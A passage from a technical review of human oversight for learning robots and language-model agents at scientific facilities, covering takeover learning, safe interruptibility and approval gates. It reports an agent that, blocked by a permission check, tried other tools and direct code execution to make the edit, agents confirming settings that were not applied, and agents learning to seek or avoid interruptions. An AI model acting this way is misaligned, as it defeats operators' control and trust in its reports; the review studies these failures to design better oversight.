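| Data for reinforcement learning | "Right" gains or loses value depending on whether the module ends up in the slot | The robot collects enough experience to estimate values |
| Sign of bad behavior | The actions before the takeover lose value | The human stepped in because of what the robot did |
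| Preference | The policy moves towards "right" and away from "left" | "Right" is better than "left", though perhaps not the best action |

*Imitation* is the simplest way for the agent to learn from a takeover. In HG-DAgger, which Kelly and colleagues introduced in 2019, the human decides when to take over, and the software trains the policy to reproduce the human's actions in the situations where they occurred. These corrections cover the awkward positions that a half-trained robot reaches, which ordinary demonstrations rarely include. But the method uses no reward, so it cannot distinguish clumsy corrections from good ones.

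HIL-SERL, a method from 2025 that most of the newer work uses as its baseline, treats corrections as *data for reinforcement learning*. It trains a network Q(s, a) to estimate the reward the robot can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each recorded step, the estimate moves towards

r + γQ(s′, a′)

where r is the reward received, s′ the next situation, a′ an action that the current policy would choose there, and γ a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. The software puts the corrections both in the store of the robot's own experience and in a separate store of demonstrations, and draws equally from the two, so human actions get extra weight. If a correction leads nowhere, however, its estimated value falls and the policy can learn to do something else.

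A takeover can also count as a sign of bad behavior. As Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *UniIntervene++*, a method called RLIF gives the robot a negative reward at the moment a human intervenes. Because the robot learns from the timing of the intervention, the human's own actions do not have to be close to ideal.

Finally, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, treat a correction as a *preference* between two actions. Their policy is penalized by

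w(|a − a_human| − |a − a_robot|)

where a is the action the policy would choose now, and the bars measure the distance between two actions. The penalty shrinks as the policy moves towards the human's action and away from the rejected one. The weight w depends on how much better the human's action still looks:

w = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), with d = Q(s, a_human) − Q(s, a)

The aim is to reduce the human's influence once the robot has caught up, but w is still 0.5 when the two actions have equal value. The tasks give a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. If the estimated values also stay between 0 and 1, the target for w cannot fall below about 0.27, so an outdated correction keeps a good part of its influence.

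Preferences can convey things that the reward leaves out. In one of Mo and colleagues' tasks, a robot gets the same reward however it presses a bell. Operators intervened when the arm strayed into positions where it might knock the bell over. A policy trained without the preferences tended to rush sideways into the bell, while one trained with them approached it from above.

### How good the corrections are

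The best evidence on the quality of corrections comes from *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026). Eight people experienced in controlling robots remotely each supervised three simulated tasks while the robot learned with HIL-SERL. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, about 40,000 of them under human control. To judge the corrections, the researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task and a function that estimates the value of any action.

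By this measure, the human's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. After the average human correction, the robot would take 3.16 times as many steps to reach the goal as after the best available action. The figure was 1.91 for demonstrations, in which a person performs the whole task, so people seem to do worse when they take over partway through. Of the complete takeovers, 83.0% made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and 30.1% left the robot further from the goal.

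These figures may underrate the operators, because the learned function that scored them had its own way of doing the task. If the reference policy always grasps an object from the left, a good grasp from the right may score badly. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the trained robots often solved the tasks differently from the people who had corrected them.

The robot's individual actions were about equally good at the moments when people in the study intervened and when they did not, but its recent progress had usually stalled or reversed before a takeover. A model based on stalled progress identified 61% of the steps at which people intervened, compared with 45% for a model based on bad individual actions. But only 17.5% of the steps flagged by the stalled-progress model were real interventions, so much about the timing remains unexplained. The participants were also supposed to intervene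 when the robot seemed unsuccessful or made too little progress, which may have contributed to the pattern.

Corrections are harder still with a humanoid robot. *ROVE* (2026) describes operators who control one with their own bodies, through motion capture and a headset. Before a takeover, they have to match their posture to the robot's as closely as they can. Even skilled operators then hesitate, pull a hand back or take time to get used to the robot's position. A policy trained to imitate these takeovers with HG-DAgger often hesitated too, and it did worse on both tasks tested than a policy trained on demonstrations alone.

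*ROVE* estimates which parts of a takeover make progress and trains the policy to favor them. Over three rounds of collecting data and retraining, success rose from 45.0% to 80.0% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster. The method also treats the takeover as a sign of failure, but it places the penalty at the end of the operator's adjustment period so that fumbling during that period does not count as recovery. Moving the penalty to the start of the takeover, with other settings unchanged, lowered whiteboard success from 65% to 50%. This effect is plausible, but it rests on 13 successes versus 10, in 20 trials each.

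Imitation remains a sensible choice when the corrections are good. In simulations by Teegavarapu and colleagues, HG-DAgger kept up with the reinforcement-learning methods when the artificial supervisor was flawless, but fell behind as the supervisor got worse.

### Taking over before the mistake

When an operator takes over late, the robot is already in a bad position, so some of the operator's effort goes into undoing damage. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, give the operator a headset that shows the robot's planned motion as a trail of colored points in the real workspace. The policy plans 30 movements at a time and executes 20 a second, so the trail covers the next 1.5 seconds. A new plan appears every half second, even while the operator is in control, and the operator hands control back when the displayed plan looks right.

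The PHIL system pairs each plan that the operator rejected with the movements the robot then made, and trains the policy to prefer those movements. After five episodes with corrections, average success across tasks was 70.3% with one type of policy and 76.9% with another, compared with 44.0% and 57.8% using HG-DAgger without previews.

This comparison changes two things at once, the preview and the way the policy learns. Jiang and colleagues separated them in a further test on four tasks, with 25 trials per task in each condition. The averages over the four tasks are:

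| Corrections | Trained by imitation | Trained by preference |
|---|---|---|
| Without preview | 37% | 31% |
| Two episodes with preview, three without | 52% | 12% |
| With preview | 40% | 54% |

Previews hardly helped when the policy only imitated the corrections, and on towel folding the success rate was lower with them. They helped a great deal when the policy learned from preferences. One reason may be that the rejected plan and the correction start from the same position, before anything has gone wrong, so the policy compares ways to do the task rather than ways to recover from a mistake.

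With mixed corrections (the middle row), imitation had its best result, almost equal to the full PHIL system, and preference training had its worst. Imitation may have improved because a robot needs some examples of recovery as well as examples of doing the task properly, but that does not explain why preference training did worse. With five episodes of corrections per condition, chance differences between episodes could also have had a large effect.

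Previews had a clearer effect on how the robots moved. Policies trained on late corrections often made recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong, such as backing away from an object they could have grasped. Jiang and colleagues report roughly a tenth as many of these movements after training on corrections made with a preview.

### When interruptions distort learning

A takeover changes what the robot experiences and can teach it something nobody intended. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) give the example of a robot that can either sort boxes in a warehouse or do the more valuable job of fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a human switches the robot off and carries it inside. The robot may learn to stay indoors instead of fetching boxes.

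The same problem arises when an agent chooses between two routes. Halfway along route 1, the agent can continue, for a reward of 10, or stop, for a reward of 0. Half the time, a human interrupts the agent by replacing "continue" with "stop". Route 2 always gives a reward of 6.

Two standard learning methods, Sarsa and Q-learning, both learn that continuing is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0. They differ in how they value the earlier decision to set out on route 1:

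- Sarsa moves this value towards the value of the action *actually executed* halfway. That is 10 half the time and 0 the other half, so the estimate settles at about 5. Route 2 pays 6, and the agent avoids route 1.
- Q-learning moves it towards the value of the *best* action available halfway. That is always 10, so the agent keeps choosing route 1 however often the human stops it.

This depends on how the software records the interruption. If the log shows "continue, reward 0" when the human made the agent stop, both methods learn that continuing is worth 5 on average, and the Q-learning agent avoids route 1 too.

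Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if interruptions do not, in the long run, prevent it from learning the behavior that would be best without them. They proved that Q-learning has this property and that ordinary Sarsa does not. Sarsa acquires it if the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy in place of the one executed. The proof for Q-learning has several conditions:

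- There are finitely many situations, and the agent can get from any one of them to any other.
- Rewards are bounded, and the size of the learning steps shrinks neither too fast nor too slowly.
- Whether the human interrupts depends only on the current situation.
- The agent explores less and less, but still tries every action in every situation infinitely often.

The human may interrupt increasingly often, as long as the agent still gets enough uninterrupted attempts. For example, the chance of an interruption on the nth visit to a situation can be 1 − 1/√n, provided that exploration fades no faster than 1/√n. On the 10,000th visit, that chance would be 99%.

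No real robot meets all these conditions. Robots learn for thousands of steps, not infinitely many, and they estimate values with neural networks, which the proof does not cover. Teegavarapu and colleagues' participants reacted to recent events as well as the current situation. This is probably a minor problem for Q-learning, which can learn from actions regardless of who chose them. HIL-SERL's update uses an action from the robot's own policy, much like the corrected version of Sarsa, which is a reason to expect some resistance to the distortion but does not guarantee it.

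A perfectly interruptible agent may not always be desirable. The robot should ignore interruptions caused by rain, because rain has no bearing on how well it fetches boxes. But if the operator stops the agent because route 1 leads through a group of people, an agent that still values the route at 10 will take it again, and the operator will have to stop it every time. RLIF's negative reward would teach the agent to avoid the route, which is right in this case but wrong in the case of rain. The software cannot distinguish the two cases from the takeover alone. Operators could record a reason for each takeover, and the software could then apply the penalty only where the robot's behavior was at fault.

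An agent can also learn to *seek* interruptions. Q-OIL gives the robot a bonus for every step under human control, to encourage it to explore the places people steer it to. With a single estimate of value, this bonus spreads backwards to the steps before the takeover. If dropping a part reliably brings a human whose help earns a bonus of 0.5, then dropping the part becomes worth nearly 0.5 more. Teegavarapu and colleagues prevent this by keeping two estimates. The one that guides the policy moves towards

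r + b + γQ_task(s′, a′)

where b is the bonus and Q_task is an estimate trained on the task's reward alone. The bonus then counts for the human-controlled step itself and does not reach the mistake that led to it. In simulation, success was stable for bonuses between 0.01 and 0.5. With a single estimate, it fell as the bonus grew.

The method also worked on physical robots. In the hardest test, a two-armed robot had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. It succeeded in 15 of 30 trials, while a similar method without the bonus never succeeded. Humans controlled 18.1% of the training steps, compared with 25.2% without the bonus.

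### Software that does the intervening

Since people often step in when progress stalls, software that can detect a stall could do part of their job. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, built such a system on top of HIL-SERL. It estimates how close the robot is to success, as a value V between 0 and 1, and calculates a risk from the last K changes in that value:

Risk = (1 − V) Σ γᵢ(ε − ΔVᵢ)

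Here ε is the progress expected per step, ΔVᵢ is the progress made i steps ago, and γᵢ is a weight that is smaller for older steps. Suppose the robot is expected to progress by 0.02 per step but makes no progress for five steps. If we ignore the weights, the risk is 0.07 when V is 0.3, but only 0.01 when V is 0.9. The system therefore tolerates a pause near the end of the task, when the robot may be making a careful final adjustment.

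When the risk passes a threshold, the software searches a memory of past interventions for a similar situation, retrieves a promising position that the robot reached afterwards, and steers the arm towards it. A human can still take over if this fails.

Deng and colleagues compared the system with plain HIL-SERL on five tasks with one robot arm. The share of training steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%, which the abstract reports as "57% fewer human interventions". Average success rose by 7 percentage points, from 81% to 88%, which the abstract reports as a relative improvement of 8.6%. With 20 trials per task, that is 88 successes in 100 trials against 81, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

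The reduction in human control is much larger, but it covers only the training runs and excludes the work behind the earlier rollouts that filled the memory. The system also depends on its estimate of progress, and Deng and colleagues warn that a poor estimate would trigger recovery too early or too late.

In a later paper from the same group, Lin and colleagues tested the original system again on a partly different set of tasks. It no longer beat the baseline, HIL-SERL, on success rate (both reached 83.67%), but humans controlled 18.84% of its steps, compared with 54.03% for HIL-SERL. On the whiteboard-wiping task, humans controlled 30.5% of HIL-SERL's steps in the first paper and 63.11% in the second, though its success rate was 85% in both. The amount of human intervention evidently depends on more than the algorithm, so percentages from different experiments are hard to compare.

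UniIntervene++, a new system, learns during training whether to leave control with the robot's policy, steer the arm back towards a demonstrated path, or run a task-specific program built from simple movements. It occasionally withholds help to check what the policy can do by itself. The average success rate was 89.67%, and humans controlled only 0.77% of the steps. In a ring-moving task, as the policy improved, its share of control rose from 36% to 91%.

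Humans and software together still controlled 56% of the training steps, slightly more than humans did under HIL-SERL. In a separate test without the task-specific program, success on both tasks dropped to zero. The system saves human effort during training mainly because it already has a program that can do much of the task.

### From robot arms to scientific instruments

A robot that drops a part can usually pick it up again, and a person can reset the scene for the next attempt. UniIntervene++ needed 18,000 to 82,000 steps per task, many of them failures. The agent that studied the MnPS₃ flake was limited to 100 spectra on a sample that the beam damages. An operator who takes over after the beam has burned a spot can save the rest of the flake but cannot restore the spot. Such damage also violates a condition of Orseau and Armstrong's proof, because no action can undo it.

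An agent at a microscope takes too few measurements to learn from takeovers the way HIL-SERL does. Learning from preferences is more promising because each correction gives a direct comparison. If an operator rejects the point the agent proposes to measure next and picks another, the software could store the pair and learn which kinds of structure the operator favors. However, the robot studies give no reason to assume that operators pick better points than the agent does.

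A person can also be too slow to intervene. The beam finished the overview image of the flake in 40 milliseconds, before anyone could have reacted. Software can be too slow as well. Johannsmeier and Narang drove a robot arm against a hard surface with a rule to stop when the force passed 10 newtons. The software checked the force ten times a second, and by the time the arm stopped, the force had peaked at 22.5 newtons with their controller and 46.5 with a simpler one. Preventing damage within a single action therefore requires an interlock or a fast controller.

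Operators can still take over between actions, or during slow ones such as moving the stage or bringing a tip towards a surface. A preview suits these cases well because the microscope can show the next point or scan path on the overview image and wait, giving the operator far longer than 1.5 seconds to object. Approval gates for language-model agents similarly have a human approve whole plans before they run. A laboratory that stops and calls for remote repair also gives the human time, but its equipment sits idle in the meantime.

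If an operator blocks the beam during a measurement to protect the sample, the software should mark that measurement as interrupted and leave it out of the training data. If the software instead stores the missing signal as a reward of zero, the surrogate model will predict low rewards for that point and for every similar patch, including undamaged ones.

That causes the same problem as in route 1. Without a result from the point, the model's prediction and uncertainty there don't change, so the agent will propose the same point next and the operator will have to block it again. If the reason for stopping still holds, the operator should also exclude the point or the region around it from the agent's search, which changes the policy as well as stopping the single action.

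## Overseeing language-model agents at beamlines, accelerators and microscopes

An operator who blocks one measurement and then closes the region around it uses two controls, one for the action and one for the search. With an agent built on a language model, the operator could type "stop, and stay out of that corner" and leave the software to do both. Several research facilities are now testing such agents. Many of these facilities are synchrotrons, ring-shaped accelerators whose electrons give off intense X-rays that travel down beamlines to the experiment stations.

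A language model by itself only produces text. *Lightfall* (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a program that gives the model a set of tools, lets it choose which to use, and returns the results to it until it has done what the user asked. A tool might move a motor, start a scan or write a file. The program around the model, which engineers call the *harness*, passes the model's requests to the tools and stores the conversation.

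### Several kinds of control in one conversation

The operators in earlier sections tuned an agent by changing a number, a formula or a list of candidates. Operators of a language-model agent can use the same chat box to tune the policy and to intervene in execution. They tune the policy when they restate the goal ("find the edge of this region instead of its brightest point") or edit the strategy ("take smaller steps near the edge"), and they intervene in execution when they approve a single command ("yes, move the stage").

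The operator no longer has to write code, but the agent has to turn their words into settings. Changing β from 1 to 2 directly makes the formula use 2 from then on, whereas if the operator asks for smaller steps, the agent has to decide how small, then find, edit and restart the right program, and it can get any of these wrong. It may also be unclear how long an instruction applies, since "don't measure there" might refer to the next point or to the rest of the run. The agent will probably reply that it has understood even if it hasn't, so the operator has to check the settings or watch where the instrument goes next.

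An operator can choose a policy without noticing, by accepting default settings. Pandolfi and colleagues describe a session at the Advanced Light Source, a synchrotron in Berkeley, with Lightfall, a beamline control system that has a built-in language-model agent. A scientist asked for an autonomous scan of one detector's signal over a range of two motor positions, with default settings for everything else. The agent passed the job to a separate program that uses a Gaussian process. By default, that program measures ten spread-out points and then samples where its predictions are most uncertain, which suits mapping a signal better than finding its peak. The agent listed the defaults in a summary at launch, which gave the scientist a chance to object.

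### Which of these agents learn

None of the systems in this section retrains its language model during an experiment. If the agent learns, it does so somewhere else:

- *In a surrogate model.* The language model sets up a Gaussian process that does the learning, as in the Lightfall scan.
- *In a memory.* The software saves corrections and outcomes as short texts and shows the model the relevant ones later.
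- *In skills.* These are written procedures that the agent loads when it needs them, and in some systems it may rewrite them.

An agent that uses none of these only follows instructions, although it can still react to what has happened earlier in the conversation.

For the operator, the difference is how much of the agent's later behavior an approval or correction affects. Approving a search that uses a surrogate model means accepting a rule, much as approving a conditional plan does. If the agent has a memory, a correction typed today can change what it does for someone else next month.

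### A plan the operator can read first

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2026) describes the Accelerator Assistant, an agent that works on the Advanced Light Source's accelerator itself. The control system has more than 230,000 channels, which are named values that software can read or set. A mistake that loses the beam stops experiments at more than 40 beamlines for at least half an hour. The agent therefore has to write a complete plan, including which steps depend on which results, before it uses any tool.

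The demonstration concerned the accelerator's insertion devices, magnets with an adjustable gap that make the electrons emit X-rays. The user wanted to know whether the height of the beam depended on the direction in which a gap was moving. From one request of four sentences, the agent did the following:

1. It converted "the last three days" into dates.
2. It looked up which channels "ID gap" and "beam size" referred to.
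3. It retrieved the archived gaps and calculated the smallest and largest value for each device.
4. It wrote a script to move each device from its largest gap to its smallest and back, in 30 steps each way, with five measurements of the beam at every step.
5. It ran the script and plotted the results, which showed no significant dependence on direction.

Operators can set the software to require approval at every step or only at sensitive ones. At the Advanced Light Source, an operator must approve any script that changes the machine before it runs, so approval comes between steps 4 and 5. One approval covers about 60 gap settings per device. No choice in the script depends on the data, so the operator is approving a long list of actions rather than a policy. The agent followed instructions in this task and did not learn, since the beam measurements did not affect where it measured next.

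Hellert and colleagues report that preparation took a few minutes instead of several hours, while the measurement still took about an hour. The several hours are an estimate of how long an expert would need; nobody timed an expert on the same task. The paper shows that an operator can stop the agent at the gate, but it doesn't report how many plans operators rejected or corrected, or how well they recognize a bad plan.

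Step 2 is probably the hardest to check, because a wrong channel name looks much like a right one. Lightfall's agent made a similar mistake when a scientist asked for a control panel to move samples through a load lock, the small airlock by which they enter the vacuum chamber. The agent listed the device it would use for each of the scientist's terms and marked one match as uncertain, but it also assigned "LL Z" to the wrong device without any warning. The scientist corrected both, which required knowing the beamline's hardware by name.

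### Asking only when the stakes are high

Requiring approval for every change makes sense on a machine where one bad setting can interrupt dozens of experiments. At a single beamline, most actions are harmless, and constant prompts would slow the work and might teach people to click "yes" without reading. Lightfall asks for approval in the chat only before high-stakes actions, including motor moves beyond a distance that staff can set and destructive changes to a scan, such as aborting and resetting it. The user's login also limits the agent, which has fewer tools when working for a visitor than when working for staff. A logbook records every tool call with its settings and the person responsible.

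The length of a move is a rough measure of its danger. A short move towards a detector can do more harm than a long one away from it, and ten small moves can add up to a large one without triggering the prompt, unless the software keeps a running total. Pandolfi and colleagues rely on interlocks and motor limits, rather than the prompts, to prevent damage or injury.

During the tests, the agent tried to make a trivial change, renaming a label on a panel, and a permission check blocked the edit. It then tried to overwrite the file with a different tool, and after that to run code directly. Other checks blocked both attempts, and the agent stopped and asked the user how to proceed. The developers had to guard more than the editing tool, because otherwise the agent would have made the change without anyone's consent.

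Lightfall has been tested at one station of the Advanced Light Source since early 2026. The evidence on panel design comes from 10 to 20 informal requests, made with a developer present to step in. Pandolfi and colleagues acknowledge they do not yet have a tested policy for when the agent may act unattended and when it should call someone.

### Permission that loosens with experience

A laboratory can also decide how much freedom to give the agent based on how well it has done so far. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, did this with a scanning tunneling microscope, which images single atoms by measuring a tiny current between a surface and a sharp metal tip. The image depends on the last few atoms of the tip, which nobody can see directly. When the image is bad, operators reshape the tip by tapping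 it into the surface or applying a short voltage pulse, then take another image. This can take an expert hours of trial and error.

The agent learned the job as an apprentice:

1. At first it had to ask permission before acting. The operator taught it the procedures and how to tell dirt on the surface from a faulty tip.
2. Later it could act more freely, while the operator followed the instrument's screen and the agent's transcript and corrected mistakes.
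3. In a "graduation run" it produced a good tip with two messages from the operator. In this run the operator had to correct the way it set the shaking amplitude, because a gradual ramp made each shake far longer than the agent had planned.
4. After that, it received only a prompt at the start and worked alone until it reported back.

The agent saved what it learned in a set of skills and a memory, which held 40 entries by the end. However much freedom it had, it could use only the controls the operator had listed in its workspace, and commands that changed the instrument stayed off until the operator enabled them.

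Before the agent's first unaided run, the researchers deliberately spoiled the tip. The agent repaired it in 71 minutes, raising a score for how clearly the atomic lattice stands out in the image from 20.7 to 295.4. In another run, a different language model prepared a different tip in 116 minutes despite a jammed motor, which the prompt mentioned. That tip scored lower, at 79.5, but a human expert accepted both. A smaller model with the same prompt and the same jam failed. One model's success is evidently not enough reason to trust another, so a laboratory that changes the model should test the agent again before giving it the same freedom.

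The experiment also shows a limit of approving commands one at a time. In the 116-minute run, the agent applied two identical 5-volt, one-millisecond pulses. The first made the tip worse and the second sharpened it. An operator who approved both would have followed normal practice but could not have predicted either result. Approval can catch a command that is wrong from the start, but finding out that a reasonable command turned out badly requires a measurement afterwards. The harness therefore takes preset measurements after each change and gives them to the agent before its next decision.

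Even with this feedback, the agent ran into trouble when something happened that its training had not covered:

| Hidden problem | What the agent concluded | What the human did |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers had bent the tip on purpose | It claimed success too early, later suspected a second point on the tip, and finally stopped | Rejected the claim, then took over, but could not get a full image of the lattice either |
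| The motor that moves the tip across the sample had jammed | It thought the tip had moved off the crystal | Told the agent about the jam and raised the motor's voltage |
| The reachable part of the sample was dirty | It proposed replacing or reshaping the tip | Turned the sample holder by 120 degrees, after which the agent succeeded in 29 minutes |

In each case the agent noticed that something was wrong but did not find the cause. The human did better partly because of physical access. The agent could not turn the holder, and the researchers had disabled its control of the motor voltage for safety. With the bent tip, the expert did little better than the agent.

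Good performance on routine work is therefore limited evidence of how an agent will handle an unfamiliar fault. The article gives no rule for when the operator relaxed the permissions, and the unaided successes were two runs on the same instrument with the same material. A cautious laboratory could loosen permissions separately for each type of action and tighten them again whenever measurements stop matching the agent's predictions.

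### Corrections that outlast the session

Vriza, Prince and colleagues (2025), in *Operating advanced scientific instruments with AI agents that learn on the job*, measured how much a memory of human corrections helps. They worked at Argonne National Laboratory with an X-ray nanoprobe, which scans samples with a very fine beam, and with a robot that makes thin polymer films. When a user explains or corrects something, a background agent decides whether it is worth keeping and, if so, stores the problem with the advice. For each new task, the software finds the most similar stored problems and adds their advice to the model's instructions. In the robot work, a human also had to approve the code before it ran.

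The robot tasks ranged from moving a vial to making a complete film under conditions the agent had found in a research paper. Without corrections, all the models did worse as tasks required more steps. Stored corrections improved them all. At the nanoprobe, corrections helped the models call the right function with the right settings, but didn't help them read a particle's position from an image. Each model had only four trials at each nanoprobe task. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, are also old now, so newer ones may have less difficulty with images.

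A stored correction can change the agent's policy, as takeovers do for a robot arm, but a single sentence may be enough. This is efficient when the advice is right, but the software may still retrieve advice that is wrong, or that applies only to one sample, for a task that looks similar. One entry in the tunneling microscope agent's memory avoids this by specifying that a sequence of motor steps is safe on one sample and dangerous on another.

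*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that agents only propose additions to shared memories and skills. A scientist would review each proposal, and the software would record who taught the lesson, on which instrument and with what evidence, so that staff could withdraw it later. The tunneling microscope agent had more freedom and updated its own memory and skills during its runs. That seems acceptable with one agent and one team of experts, but a bad lesson would do more harm at a facility that shares lessons among many beamlines.

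### Where to put the approval gate

Du and colleagues draw on agents in use at the Advanced Photon Source, the synchrotron at Argonne. They recommend placing the approval gate in the harness, because that is where the operator interacts with the agent. One of their tool servers can run the instruments of dozens of beamlines, and it deliberately has no approval step. Separate prompts in each tool server would follow different rules and might appear where the operator could not see them. But anyone who connects a harness without a gate gets an agent that moves hardware without review.

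They also advise giving the agent a few large tools instead of many small ones. To take an image, it should call one function with the position and step size, and leave the motors, shutter and detector to tested code. Their main reason is reliability, but large tools also help the operator. It is easier to judge whether an image of a certain area makes sense than to judge a dozen separate hardware commands.

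Some of their advice concerns things that an agent might wrongly report as done. The agent's memory of a user's approval is no substitute for the authorization record. If a user cancels an operation, the agent should not report it as cancelled until the instrument's control software confirms it. If a command gets no reply, the instrument may still have accepted it, so the harness should check before resending it. Otherwise a sample could receive the same X-ray dose twice.

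AutoPILOT, a tool under development for several beamlines at the Advanced Photon Source, applies the approval principle. Its agent can look up devices and draft commands, but the user reviews each draft before it joins the queue. For data analysis, Du and colleagues suggest increasing the agent's autonomy in stages. The agent proposes a plan, and the user approves particular steps, inspects the results, and reruns only the steps that need changing. This is advice from engineers who run such systems, and the paper does not compare accidents or errors under different oversight arrangements.

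### Fifty hours at one beamline

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-Ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) follows one scientist and a team of agents through three sessions at a beamline of the National Synchrotron Light Source II, at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The sessions totaled more than 50 active hours. The system, VISION-CC, runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The scientist mostly talked to a lead agent, which divided the work among specialist agents for operating the beamline, analyzing data, steering the search and plotting results.

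These agents wrote and repaired the measuring loop, but ordinary programs ran it. Within the loop, a Gaussian process learned from the X-ray patterns and picked each point to measure. The scientist was therefore tuning a policy in words, which the agents translated into code.

The main sample was a film of semiconductor nanorods. In some places the rods lay flat in layers, and in others they stood upright in a hexagonal pattern. The scientist's goal was to find the strongest hexagonal signal in the first session, trace the boundary of a region in the second, and map the orientation of both structures in the third.

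Luthra and colleagues timed 23 changes to the loop that the scientist requested, such as a new objective, acquisition function, search region or minimum step. The median time from the request to the first measurement of the changed loop was 22 minutes. Roughly the last 12 of those minutes came after the scientist's final approval.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes timed | 7 | 10 | 6 |
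| Median time from request | 15 min | 22 min | 53 min |
| Median time from final approval | 11 min | 17 min | 14 min |

Changes took longer in the third session, and most of the extra time seems to have passed before the approval, while the scientist and the agents worked out what to do. The change to steering by the orientation of two structures at once took 47 minutes, compared with 21 minutes in the second session for a switch to an acquisition function that follows boundaries.

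A 22-minute delay is tolerable for policy tuning but would be too long for stopping a dangerous move. To stop one, the scientist could interrupt the motors by hand or close a small bridge program, which immediately cut the agents off from the beamline.

Luthra and colleagues estimate from memory that changing an autonomous experiment at this beamline used to take a few hours, and that a basic setup took about six. With VISION-CC, setup took 100 to 133 minutes per session. No other group did the same experiments without the agents, so nobody knows how much of the gain came from the agents rather than from a practised team or better-prepared software.

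The agents made 445 edits to the loop's programs, changing about 27,000 lines, or more than 500 per active hour. No scientist could have reviewed that much code while also running an experiment, and no human read most of it. The scientist instead oversaw goals, proposals and results, writing less than 1% of the conversation text but making about a third of the recorded decisions.

### Who caught the errors

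The transcripts contain 392 corrections, in which someone showed that an earlier statement or action was wrong. In over a third of them, the only thing to fix was a mistaken belief, such as a wrong diagnosis.

| Who caught the error | Session 1 (87 errors) | Session 2 (162) | Session 3 (143) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scientist | 20% | 9% | 18% |
| The lead agent | 47% | 41% | 48% |
| The specialist agents | 33% | 51% | 34% |

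Over the three sessions, the agents caught 85% of the errors and the scientist caught 15%. The agents had introduced most of the errors, and in 88 cases the lead agent caught its own mistake. In the second session, the lead agent had a smaller context window, so its software condensed the conversation 21 times. Luthra and colleagues think this may be why the specialists had to correct so many of the lead agent's statements about their work.

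The scientist caught fewer errors, but some were ones the agents had been unable to see in their own records. In the third session, the scientist asked for a minimum step of 0.01 millimeters between measurements, and the lead agent checked the setting and confirmed it. However, the scientist saw on the map of measured points that the positions still lay on a 0.05-millimeter grid. The setting was correct, but the program that chose the points was not applying it properly. The agent in charge of the search then found and fixed the fault.

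The scientist also noticed that the search had drifted towards the hexagonal structure when it should have favored the layers, which exposed a bias in how the program scored candidates. Another time, the software had assigned orientations to patterns that had no valid peak. In each case, the scientist compared the output with what the experiment should have produced. The agents were better at tracing a fault through code and logs once someone had pointed it out. The fault hidden by the agent's confirmation was visible on the map of measured points, one of the simplest displays an operator can have.

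The scientist made 21 of the errors, mostly slips. These included a wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten, both of which the agents caught. If a memory had stored the wrong value as advice before anyone corrected it, later experiments could have used it, which is a good reason for the review that Du and colleagues propose.

The analysis agent could also interpret plots visually. When the scientist pointed out an extra peak in one pattern, the agent's first script failed to find it. The agent then looked at a plot, saw roughly where the peak was, and wrote a better script. The models that Vriza and colleagues tested struggled with such tasks, so the best division of work between people and agents is likely to keep changing.

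These percentages cover only the errors that somebody noticed and mentioned, so they do not measure how good anyone is at finding errors. There was also no session without the scientist to compare against, so the agents might eventually have found the step-size fault themselves. A stronger test would plant known faults in the loop and count how many the human and the agents each find.

### Transcripts as a means of oversight

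It is rarely possible to tell from an experimental trace why an operator or an agent made a choice. Luthra and colleagues cite work by Kalinin and others, who tried to reconstruct decisions from the event records of an atomic force microscope but could not fully recover the reasons. With language-model agents, much of the discussion is already in writing, so a reader can find out who proposed a change, who approved it, which edit carried it out and what happened next.

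The three sessions produced 4,794 messages and about 6.6 million tokens (words and word fragments), far too much for an operator to follow live. Luthra and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts afterwards. It labelled each message by its purpose, extracted ideas, decisions, findings and corrections, and linked them into chains. For most of these judgements, at least two differently worded prompts had to agree, or a further check decided.

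To test the labels, two people sorted 60 messages by purpose. A standard measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. The two people agreed on 57% of the messages, compared with about 19% expected by chance, so κ is (0.57 − 0.19)/(1 − 0.19), or 0.47, which researchers usually call moderate. The software agreed with each of them about as well (κ = 0.44 and 0.48). The sample deliberately included 17 difficult messages, and most disagreements were between neighboring categories such as "idea" and "decision".

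The results on errors depend more on the chains than on these labels. A human annotator confirmed 18 of 21 correction chains but only 8 of 13 decision chains, both small samples. Two models from another company, OpenAI, confirmed about 80% of all the correction chains. The broad pattern is therefore fairly believable, but a difference of a few percentage points between sessions may mean nothing. The annotators were probably two of the paper's authors, since their initials match. Luthra and colleagues caution that three experiments with one scientist, one beamline and one agent platform may not represent other teams.

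The paper's claim that 61% to 67% of messages involved interpretation or judgement is weaker because the human annotators agreed poorly on which messages qualified (κ between 0.22 and 0.38). This was partly because the software counted any message that contained some interpretation, while people tended to count only those that were mainly interpretation.

A transcript also contains only what the agents wrote, which can be clear but mistaken. The agent with the jammed motor logged every step it commanded, and eventually recognized that it could not determine the tip's position from this log. After 6,000 commanded steps, images of the surface showed that the tip had moved about 6.5 nanometers. An auditor therefore needs the measurements and plots alongside the conversation, with each command linked to what the instrument did afterwards.

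## Humans as occasional supervisors

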